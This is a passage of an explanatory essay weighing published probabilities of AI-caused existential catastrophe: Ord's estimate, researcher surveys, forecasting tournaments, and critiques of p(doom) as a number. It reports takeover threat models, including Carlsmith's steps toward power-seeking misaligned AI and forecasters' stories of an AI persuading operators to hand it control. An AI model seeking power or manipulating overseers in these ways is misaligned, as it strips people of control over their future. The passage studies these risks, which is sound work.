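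The respondents sounded calmer on other questions. When asked about the next thirty years, 83 percent thought AI-made false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main worry. These answers don't contradict the 10 percent estimate, since a person can accept a risk that large and still worry more about other things. But they suggest that many researchers who give that estimate don't give the danger the priority that Ord does.

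### Forecasters and AI safety leaders

Participants at the 2008 Oxford conference put the risk from AI at 5 percent, half of Ord's figure, but they put the risk of extinction from all causes at 19 percent, slightly above his one in six, according to Aird's database. Their total was similar to Ord's because they rated some other risks higher. They put nuclear war at 1 percent, for example, ten times his estimate.

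In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risk with 80 specialists in particular dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting ordinary political and economic events. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued about them in teams for several months.

The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, about eight times lower. Neither group changed its estimate much after months of argument. For 2030, the superforecasters' figure was one in a million, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Individual answers varied far more than the medians. Even without the seven people who answered zero, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

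IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's result as about 3 percent, but that is only the specialists' figure, and more than half of the participants were superforecasters. The tournament ended shortly before ChatGPT came out, so neither group had seen the progress that later alarmed many researchers.

The institute's later questions differ more from Ord's. In spring 2026 it asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's people, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave roughly a 25 percent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. Humanity could recover from either disaster. The question about deaths would also exclude a bloodless AI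 takeover, which Ord would count.

Some of the highest estimates come from people who work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Nine gave 70 percent or more.

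The survey question didn't mention AI, so the right comparison is Ord's one in six for all risks combined. AI is surely most of what the attendees fear, but one thought the risk came mainly from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Another put extinction below 10 percent and thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, though not necessarily bad. Such an answer raises the survey's average even though the outcome isn't what Ord calls an existential catastrophe.

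### Individual estimates and their methods

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith produced the most detailed calculation in 2021. He divided the route to an AI takeover by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, on the condition that the earlier steps had happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, act strategically and have very advanced abilities: 65 percent.
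2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80 percent.
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use: 40 percent.
4. Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage: 65 percent.
5. Their power grows until humanity as a whole has permanently lost its own: 40 percent.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

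0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith thought advanced AI was more likely to arrive than Ord did, even over a shorter period. But his last five steps multiply to only about 8 percent, compared with Ord's 20 percent chance of catastrophe once AI surpasses people. He later raised his total to about 10 percent, the same as Ord's, without publishing new numbers for the steps, so readers can't tell which ones changed.

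In 2022 a health economist used Carlsmith's steps to argue for a much lower figure, in an essay for a contest that the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, held to test its own views on AI. The economist asked 42 people to estimate the probability of each step and used the spread of their answers to model the uncertainty. The resulting best estimate was about 1.6 percent, with the true risk more likely than not to be below 3 percent. The method came from earlier work by Ord, Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler.

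A small example shows why the result is so low. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 1 percent or 99 percent. There are four equally likely combinations. In three of them the catastrophe has less than a 1 percent chance, but in the fourth it has a 98 percent chance, which raises the average risk to 25 percent.

A person who can't tell which of the four worlds she lives in should put the risk at 25 percent, because that is how often someone in her position would experience the catastrophe. The essay gives a good reason to find out which kind of world this is, but not much reason to lower Ord's figure, since the risk can average 10 percent even if this world is probably safe. The low result also depends on the steps varying independently. If whatever makes alignment hard also makes a rogue system hard to stop, the dangerous combinations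 are more common than in the model.

Garfinkel's estimate was between 0.1 and 1 percent for the next century, and he had lowered it by a factor of ten as he lost confidence in the classic arguments. He said AI was the only estimate in Ord's table that he meaningfully disagreed with. He thought his own figure was low for somebody in the field but still high enough to justify a lot of work. When someone suggested that people convinced by the classic arguments should say about 10 percent and everybody else about 1 percent, Garfinkel found both numbers reasonable, but he thought people who fully accepted the arguments might be justified in giving a much higher figure.

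The estimates that made news in September 2026 were given without calculations. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at over 10 percent, as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported. The same week, Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade wasn't an unreasonable estimate, but that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

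Christiano has given different numbers for different questions. In 2019 he said that failure to align AI would reduce the expected value of the future by about 10 percent, and called this "kind of a random number". In 2023 he gave roughly a 20 percent chance of an AI takeover, and about a 50 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. In a lecture in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thought it would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real probability was much lower, because people won't take the fastest path, but he called it exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He also said that any such number is a subjective opinion, because there is no model or reference class to calculate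 it from.

### The estimates side by side

| Who | When | Event | By when | Median or single figure | Mean | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | AI destroys humanity's long-term potential | about 2120 | 10% | – | 1 |
| Oxford conference | 2008 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 5% | – | – |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | no limit | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
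| AI researchers | 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | no limit | 10% | 18.3% | 1,489 across three wordings |
| Tournament's AI specialists | 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% | – | fewer than 80 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | – | 89 |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% | 59 |
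| Fodor | 2020 | AI usurps humanity | about 2120 | 0.05% | – | 1 |
| Garfinkel | 2020 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | about 2120 | 0.1–1% | – | 1 |
| Carlsmith | 2021, later revised | Power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2070 | 5%, then about 10% | – | 1 |
| Contest essay | 2022 | Catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, if somebody builds AGI | no limit | 1.6% | – | 42 |
| Hubinger | 2026 | AI kills everyone | 2036 | over 10% | – | 1 |
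| Christiano | 2026 | AI takeover on the fastest path | about 2029 | about 50% | – | 1 |

The choice of event can account for a large gap by itself. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that if AI took over, the chance of literal human extinction would be about 25 percent. His colleague Buck Shlegeris, who mostly agrees, puts an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent. Together these imply a chance of extinction of about 9 percent:

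0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09

Shlegeris's 35 percent and Hubinger's "over 10 percent" could therefore describe almost the same view. If every catastrophe in Ord's one in ten were a takeover, Greenblatt's guess would imply a 2.5 percent chance of extinction, close to the 3 percent from the tournament's AI specialists. The superforecasters' estimate would still be well below his, but by a factor of six or seven rather than the 26 in the table.

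Some surveys ask about a far less severe event than Ord does. IDM reports on a 2026 MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study counted more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. A reader who knows only the percentage might think these experts were far more pessimistic than Ord.

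Time spans matter just as much. Ord and Hubinger both say about 10 percent, but Ord allows a century and Hubinger a decade. To convert one to the other, suppose that the risk is the same in every decade, so that humanity has a 90 percent chance of getting through each one. Hubinger's chance of extinction over a century would then be:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

Under the same assumption, Ord's figure comes to only about 1 percent per decade:

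1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.01

If the risk were constant, the two estimates would differ by about a factor of ten over a decade. But a constant risk is a poor description of what either Ord or Hubinger expects. If the danger comes mainly while people are first building superintelligence, and humanity is fairly safe afterwards, Hubinger's figure for the century might be only a little above his figure for the decade. His estimate for the century could therefore be anywhere from just over 10 percent to 65 percent, depending on how the risk changes over time, which he doesn't specify in his post.

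The estimates also differ in how much they assume people will do about the danger. Christiano's coin flip assumes that developers go as fast as they can, so it is better compared with the rough one in five for AI under business as usual than with Ord's one in ten. Even then, Christiano is far more worried, and about a much shorter period. The researcher surveys don't specify how much people will do, so two respondents with identical beliefs about the technology could give different answers because one trusts governments more.

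### How independent are the estimates?

Aird converted eight estimates of existential risk from all dangers into a chance per century. Their median was 17.6 percent, close to Ord's one in six, but the estimates do not form a consensus. They range from about 1 to 51 percent, and they include Ord's own figure and Rees's even chance that civilisation would not survive the century.

Aird warns that the estimates are "unlikely to be very independent", because many of the people behind them had probably seen each other's numbers and talked at length. Some people also deliberately adjust their estimates to account for other people's views. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, gave about 5 percent for one kind of AI catastrophe and said this was his opinion before any such adjustment. Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50 percent, but that he lowered it to between 10 and 20 percent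 after considering what others thought. Adjusting is sensible, since other people may have noticed something the estimator missed, but it means that the published numbers partly repeat one another and are not fully separate opinions.

Even a modest amount of shared error makes a large survey much less informative. If *n* people's errors all have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, their average is as reliable as that of this many independent people:

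n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors in people's estimates had a correlation of one half, the 59 summit attendees' estimates would together be about as informative as two independent estimates, and so would the 1,489 researchers'. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but people who read the same arguments and see the same products released are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a slightly changed version of AI Impacts' question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. The mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' 16.2 percent. The study lists the self-selected audience, the changes to the question and two more years of progress in AI as likely reasons for the difference. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security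 chose attendees partly for their concern about such dangers. One critic also complained that the organisers had circulated essays by prominent members of the community before asking attendees for their views. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the essays.

Estimates also differ between organisations. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier survey, covered 44 people who worked on the danger. A commenter wrote that its results were about the fourth highest of some fifteen estimates at the time. The commenter had correctly predicted that staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, would give much higher numbers than everybody else. People may join an institute because they are already worried, or become more worried by working there.

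Selection can also lower the estimates. People who think AI has a good chance of ending humanity have a reason not to build it, so researchers who do build it may be more optimistic than the evidence warrants. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Their estimates may therefore be low because they haven't encountered the arguments for AI risk, rather than because they have rejected them.

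There is little sign that people simply copied Ord. AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent for extremely bad outcomes four years before the book, and their median answer to the newer question was still 5 percent three years after it. William MacAskill, who helped Ord found effective altruism, put the total existential risk for the century at about 1 percent around the time the book came out. Ord's estimate of the same risk was about seventeen times higher, so belonging to the same movement didn't dictate the number.

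A shared habit of choosing 10 percent seems more likely. Ord, Hinton and Hubinger all use the figure, and so did Christiano in 2019, when he admitted he had made it up. It is the obvious round number for a danger that someone considers serious but not probable. Researchers and safety leaders may be choosing it partly for that reason, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The superforecasters weren't following the same habit, since they gave 0.38 percent after months of hearing the specialists' case.

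## Should anyone put a number on this risk?

Ord thinks vague words are worse than a number, though giving no number may seem better when the published estimates of the risk from AI differ so widely and so many of the people who made them admit they had little evidence. His critics make three objections: that a probability for such an event means nothing, that it means something but nobody can estimate it accurately, and that publishing it does harm. People often confuse these objections, but a person can accept any one and reject the other two.

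### Ord's reasons

Ord opens chapter 6 by explaining the problems with describing risks in words instead of numbers. Some readers take "highly unlikely" to mean one in four and others take it to mean one in 50. The meaning also shifts with the stakes. If rain is highly unlikely, you can leave your umbrella at home. Calling a nuclear meltdown highly unlikely suggests that you can ignore it too, but a one in 50 chance of a meltdown would be alarming, so the phrase has to mean a lower probability there. Words also make it hard to compare risks, and Table 6.1 is meant to allow that comparison.

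He made the same point about the word "grave" to the economics writer James Pethokoukis in *Toby Ord*, a 2020 podcast episode from the American Enterprise Institute. Even a one in a thousand chance of losing everything is grave, he said, so readers can't tell from the word whether he means that or 90 percent.

Survey evidence supports Ord's choice to give a number. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports research by the forecasting company Good Judgment in which people took "distinct possibility" to mean anything from 21 to 84 percent. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, used that phrase on the eve of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In a separate survey of 1,700 people, most put a "real possibility" between about 20 and 80 percent.

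Ord's other reason for giving a number is that others can then try to improve on it. On page 379, in a passage that Pablo Stafforini reproduces on his website, he says he would "love to be pinned down" for this purpose. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it would have been "almost irresponsible" to write a whole book about these dangers and describe them only in words. A one-in-a-million danger can justify a precaution, such as wearing a seat belt on the way to the shops, but readers want to know whether he thinks the danger from AI is that small or much larger.

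Ord doesn't want readers to treat his numbers as precise. He told Pethokoukis that somebody who put the total risk at one in 60 or one in two would be "in the same ballpark" as his one in six. That range is wide, from ten times lower to three times higher, but it excludes one in 10,000, a risk that someone could still call "grave".

### Does the number mean anything?

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts his figure, which anyone could check from the same records, with the probabilities that AI researchers give for the end of humanity. A political scientist makes a similar distinction in *We're all going to die?* (2026). In his terms, people face risk when past cases show how often each outcome occurs, and uncertainty when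 there are no past cases. Under uncertainty, he argues, a percentage gives an illusion of precision. He still accepts percentages if everyone understands that they express confidence, not lottery odds.

Ord means his one in ten as a credence, or degree of belief. Even without a record of past catastrophes, a person who holds that credence should give up more to avoid such a catastrophe than someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand.

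The blogger seafloor, who works on the genetics of Alzheimer's disease, would prefer Ord to describe the risk in words and say what makes it larger or smaller. In *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk*, he says he distrusts even a measured link between a gene and the disease if the gene is very rare, and an existential catastrophe has never happened at all. He argues that Ord's estimate of a 10 to 50 percent chance of nuclear war in 1962 rules out 9 and 51 percent, and implies that Ord had some way of knowing.

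But the ends of a range for a credence are imprecise, and Ord would hardly have objected to 51 percent. He also had a reason for his range, which was the discovery that Soviet forces in Cuba had nuclear weapons ready to use. The blogger makes a better point when he asks for an account of what would raise or lower the estimate. That is a reason to add an explanation to the number, and Ord says little to explain the one in five.

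The strongest evidence that such numbers lack meaning comes from an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, which titotal describes. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2 percent. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. If the form of the question can change an answer that much, most of these people probably had no settled estimate to report.

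The experiment's participants were members of the public answering an unfamiliar question. Ord had thought about it for years, gave his figure both as a percentage and as odds, and could explain how it broke down, so his 10 percent does express a belief. The experiment is a much better objection to quick surveys, and perhaps to the answers of some researchers who complete them in a few minutes.

A number can also be meaningless because nobody has said what it is the probability of. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, by a writer who wants to reduce the risk from AI, makes this criticism of p(doom), the informal name for a person's estimate of that risk. Ord specifies a period and an event, but he leaves some doubt about which AI catastrophes he counted.

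An essay in Breakthrough Journal goes further and calls the idea of misalignment incoherent. Its two authors have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe, and they say they have no special knowledge of AI. They complain that people call a model misaligned both when it obeys a harmful instruction, such as a request for a bioweapon, and when it disobeys an instruction in order to finish its task. They add that humanity has no single will for a machine to match, since most people don't want machines to kill anyone but several armies are building machines designed to kill.

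Both points are fair criticisms of how people use the word. They matter less for Ord's probability, which is for the permanent loss of humanity's potential. People who disagree about what humanity should want could still agree that a machine had taken the choice away from them. The word is unclear mainly in borderline cases, such as a dictator who rules forever with the help of an obedient AI system.

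### Past cases, theory and judgement

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the most thorough case that nobody can get the number right. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They ask what could convince a sceptic that a particular probability is justified, and find only three candidates: past cases, a theory, and the forecaster's own judgement.

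Past cases are a good guide to risk in car insurance. An insurer has to decide which drivers count as similar, but its choice might change the estimate by only 20 percent or so. The choice is harder in politics. A forecaster who wanted to know in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

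They are mostly right, and titotal shows that even plentiful data might not help. Researchers catalogued over 13,000 terrorist attacks across 50 years and found that the death tolls closely followed a power law. Titotal extended the line to the whole human population and got a three-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause extinction in the next 50 years. He advises readers not to take this seriously, because the pattern held over about three orders of magnitude and he had extended it over another seven. A slight downward curve could make the true figure a thousand times lower. The slope had also changed a lot during the 50 years. AI accidents would be an even worse guide, because there are far fewer of them and the worry is about systems that don't exist yet.

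Theory can sometimes make up for missing data. Astronomers have watched thousands of small asteroid impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones occur, and they can use physics and nuclear tests to estimate roughly how large an asteroid would need to be to ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of when computers will match the brain's computing power. It assumes that AGI would need about as much computing as a brain, which may be false, and it doesn't cover loss of control.

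Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* illustrates the kind of theory that is missing for AI risk with an example from 1942. Scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction couldn't produce energy faster than the air could carry it away, but nobody can do a similar calculation for AI.

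But a calculation doesn't remove personal judgement. Wiblin and colleagues note that many atomic scientists still feared that the sums had missed something. Ord had written about this problem long before the book, in a paper that used safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator, as its test case. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

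P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster given sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster given flawed)

Very small estimates suffer most from this. Take Fodor's one in 2,000 for AI, and suppose there is a 5 percent chance that his reasoning is badly wrong, in which case the risk is 10 percent:

(0.95 × 0.0005) + (0.05 × 0.1) ≈ 0.0055

A small doubt about the argument raises the estimate elevenfold, to about one in 180. The same kind of doubt would lower Ord's estimate, but by a much smaller factor. If there were an even chance that his whole argument was wrong and the true risk was zero, his estimate would fall from one in ten to one in twenty.

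This doesn't prove that the risk is high, because the result depends on the 10 percent assumed for the case where Fodor is wrong, which is what he and Ord disagree about. titotal gives a good example of how modesty can mislead. He imagines asking a friend, Ed, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 percent sure of anything, so he says 5 percent. The scientific answer is about one in 14,000.

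Ord thought a sensible starting point for the chance of losing control to more intelligent machines lay between 5 and 95 percent, so he runs some risk of repeating Ed's mistake. But Ed could have remembered that giant eruptions are very rare. There is no such record for machines more intelligent than people, so we have no equally firm reason to move the starting point down towards one in 14,000 or up towards one half.

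That leaves judgement, which an interviewee in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) called "gut feeling". Narayanan and Kapoor examine the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. A quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 12 percent or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. A quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1 percent or more. The forecasters' written reasons were mostly stories. An AI system might talk its human operators into giving it control, accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or go into space for resources and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing in these stories that makes the forecasters' hunches better than anyone else's.

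A defender can reply that judgement improves when people divide the question into parts, as Carlsmith did. In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), Cappelen and a co-author similarly classify the ways humanity might survive and derive rough probabilities from the classification. The estimate for each part still rests on judgement, but readers can see where two people disagree. Ord and Fodor, for example, agree about whether AGI will arrive but differ about what happens next, which their overall estimates alone would not show.

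Dividing the question can also introduce errors. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He had listed six stages and assumed an even chance of surviving each:

0.5^6 ≈ 0.016

Trump won, and Silver later accepted that his estimate had been far too low. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring how the stages were connected, since a candidate strong enough to get through the early ones would also tend to get through the later ones. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* shows how much such calculations can vary even when the same person makes them. Its author multiplied probabilities for 11 claims, reached about 37.5 percent, and cut that to 3.38 percent to allow for his own biases. A year later he published the figure in the title, which is about five times higher, so its two decimal places don't mean much.

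### Can a good track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions is no reason to trust a number that nobody can justify. Success at forecasting elections gives nobody a reason to believe the same forecaster when she says that aliens will land within a year, because the skill may not transfer.

They also argue that ordinary track records can't show who exaggerates rare dangers. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 percent, and so gives a one-in-a-million event a 1 percent chance. F's forecasts are better, but they differ from G's only on the one event in a hundred whose true probability is below 1 percent, and luck on the other events hides the difference. They calculate that people would need around a trillion forecasts to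 be 95 percent sure of seeing F do better under the Brier score, and around a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes a forecaster when something she called nearly impossible happens.

Those numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events in this example. If they answered the same questions, they would get identical scores on every event with a true probability above 1 percent, and the luck on those events would cancel out. On the same assumptions, a rough calculation with the logarithmic score gives about 100,000 shared questions, about 1,000 of them on rare events. Researchers could ask only those 1,000, which is still far more than most forecasters ever answer but isn't impossible.

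A forecaster with a good record on freak storms would have shown that she can handle small probabilities, but still not that she understands AI. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project that tries to narrow this gap. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, is working on the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast AI disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. Their forecasts of the smaller disasters can be checked over time. So far the systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050.

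Accurate forecasts of the smaller disasters would be evidence of skill in forecasting AI, but they wouldn't show that the skill extends to a takeover. Similarly, we can't infer the chance of a terrorist attack that kills everyone from thousands of smaller attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters should focus on AI's progress and its economic effects, where forecasts can be checked against what happens.

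### Which way do the errors run?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and anyone who believes that can easily imagine it making the world worse. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who puts the risk at zero and turns out to be wrong, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the upper end of her range.

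titotal adds that a group can settle on whatever figure an eminent member happens to guess first, but that figure could as easily be too low as too high. He also lists biases that lower estimates, such as the tendency to assume that the future will resemble the present, and the wish to avoid frightening information. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they find the reasons less persuasive and set them aside, on the grounds that people who want governments to restrict freedom must prove their case. That may be a fair rule for politics. It isn't evidence about how large the risk is.

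These objections are good reasons to widen the range around one in ten, but weaker reasons to move the central estimate. The optimizer's curse is a stronger reason to lower that estimate, though nobody knows by how much.

### Who gets to choose?

Ord's estimate also depends on what he counts as a catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object to a small group making that choice for everybody. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, as Ord did, and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were criticising their own field. They say a "techno-utopian approach" dominates it and defines existential risk as the loss of an enormous amount of future value. The approach assumes that value adds up across people, that technology should transform humanity, and that the distant future matters a great deal, views most people don't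 share.

They also looked at funding. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by a Facebook co-founder and his wife, had given $99 million for biosecurity and $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of the AI work concerned existential risk. Cremer wrote in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, partly because people disagreed about whether to publish it and whether funders would turn against them. If other critics expected similar losses, some of the lowest estimates may not have been published.

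Values affect the estimate because they determine which outcomes count as existential catastrophes. If a war permanently reduced humanity to a few million contented farmers, Ord would call it an existential catastrophe, but someone who sees nothing wrong with a small and simple world would not. The two could agree completely about what will happen and still give different probabilities. The AI estimate depends less on values than most others in Ord's table, since few people of any philosophy would welcome extinction or permanent rule by machines with alien goals. Estimators can also reduce the problem by giving a separate figure for each outcome, which Ord didn't do.

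Cremer and Kemp's complaint has less force against the forecast itself, because a vote can't settle how likely a machine is to escape control. Engineers can judge whether a bridge will hold, but they don't get to decide alone how much risk the people crossing it should accept. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz makes this point about AI in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). She says that most of those who bear the risk aren't making the decisions, and that executives may think their fortunes and bunkers protect them more than they do. That is a reason to let the public know what the people building AI believe about the risk.

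### Does publishing it do good?

Véliz nevertheless thinks these forecasts do harm. She argues that predictions vary so much because "we are clueless". But she also thinks the superforecasters, who gave 0.38 percent, are probably closer to the truth than a group that gave 30.5 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. Their example is Lina Khan, who described herself as an optimist while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They want governments to ignore such figures when deciding on costly measures, such as limits on releasing AI models for anyone to download. A government has to justify restrictions to the people who lose by them, and "an expert feels that it's 10 percent" is a poor justification. They aren't asking forecasters to stop publishing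 estimates. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) republishes the essay with a preface addressed to the people who receive the numbers, especially policymakers.

Some people do misread these estimates. In a May 2026 speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), an Australian minister defined extinction as the loss of the entire species and said that Ord put the odds of this at one in six. Ord's figure also includes futures with billions of survivors. The Irish Times reported a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill everybody by 2030. If it meant Hubinger's estimate, which was the one in the news that month, it had shortened his ten-year period to about four years. Aird had worried in 2020 that people would lean too heavily on Ord's figures, and in these cases people repeated a figure but changed what it meant.

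Harford adds that forecasts are often a way to get attention, and that attention to AI comes at the expense of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Breakthrough Journal similarly argues that talk of extinction distracts from other dangers of AI. It cites a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which ruled out human extinction through nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although such a war could kill billions. The journal reasonably concludes that extinction is the wrong test for whether AI is safe, and that people should worry more about what criminals and governments might do with it. A reader can accept Ord's one in ten and still think that ordinary misuse deserves more money, but a headline about his estimate is likely to leave misuse out.

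Publishing these estimates has also told people something they wanted to know, and a figure like 10 percent is at least hard to mistake for a routine product warning. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people discovered in September 2026 that leading AI researchers routinely put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, and began to ask why companies were racing to build the technology. Harford isn't sure why the subject caught on then, but suggests that the Hugging Face attack may have helped.

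Officials have to make judgements of this kind even if they refuse to read other people's. Sullivan's "distinct possibility" was a judgement of probability that couldn't be drawn from a record of past cases, and governments had to decide how to respond to it. Britain's National Risk Register gives rough likelihoods for emergencies, some of which have few precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that wars and floods are much more like past events than an AI takeover is. This weakens the comparison, but the government still has to decide what to do about the risk from AI.

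Any decision also implies something about the probability. Suppose officials turn down a $1 billion programme that they accept would remove a tenth of the risk from AI, and suppose they value the loss at $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. The programme would be worth its cost if the risk were above one in 10,000:

$1 billion ÷ (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.0001

People who refuse to fund work on this risk act as if it were too low to justify the money, even if nobody has written down a figure. They might have other reasons, such as a better use for the money, and often nobody has thought about it. A written estimate would at least let someone argue with them.

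Narayanan and Kapoor also make implicit estimates. They say that 15 percent is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which puts the limit for optimists near one in 7,000. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. This compares the danger of two unprecedented futures, and they could defend it only with the kind of judgement they distrust. A reader who commented on the essay noticed this and wrote that uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether such policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

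It is often better to publish a range. Ord's 3 to 30 percent gives officials a fairer picture than 10 percent alone, and it is harder to turn into a headline. But people still have to judge which part of the range is most likely. Someone who thought 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent were equally likely would have an average estimate of about 2.8 percent, because the highest figure makes up most of the total.

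Yudkowsky, who thinks the danger is far greater than Ord does, also dislikes these numbers. In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he complains that people trade them at parties as they once traded predicted dates for AGI. He suggests asking people instead what minimum policy would prevent extinction. *In partial defence of p(doom)* replies that the number is a quick way to find out what to discuss. If an engineer at an AI company says less than 1 percent, the writer talks about why AI might be dangerous at all. If the engineer says 80 percent, the writer talks about what someone in that job should do.

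Yudkowsky's question is closer to what a government needs, as another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained with an example about asteroids. If people were certain to deflect every asteroid, the chance of extinction from an impact would be practically zero, but it would be foolish to cancel the deflection programme because the risk was low, since the programme is what keeps it low. Ord's one in ten has the same weakness. It already includes the efforts he expects people to make, and an official who found it reassuringly low might cut those efforts. To judge a policy, she would need one estimate of the risk with it and another without it. Ord has given both estimates for all the dangers together, but not for AI.

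## Does it matter whether the risk is one in ten or one in a hundred?

The difference hardly matters for cheap precautions against unaligned AI, but it matters a great deal for expensive ones. Ord emphasises the first point. In *The Precipice* he imagines a more sceptical reader who puts the risk at one in a hundred, and argues that their views aren't very far apart. He writes that it "doesn't take all that much evidence" to move somebody from one figure to the other. He adds that they might not differ much about what to do either, since a risk of either size would be "a key global priority".

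### How much evidence lies between them?

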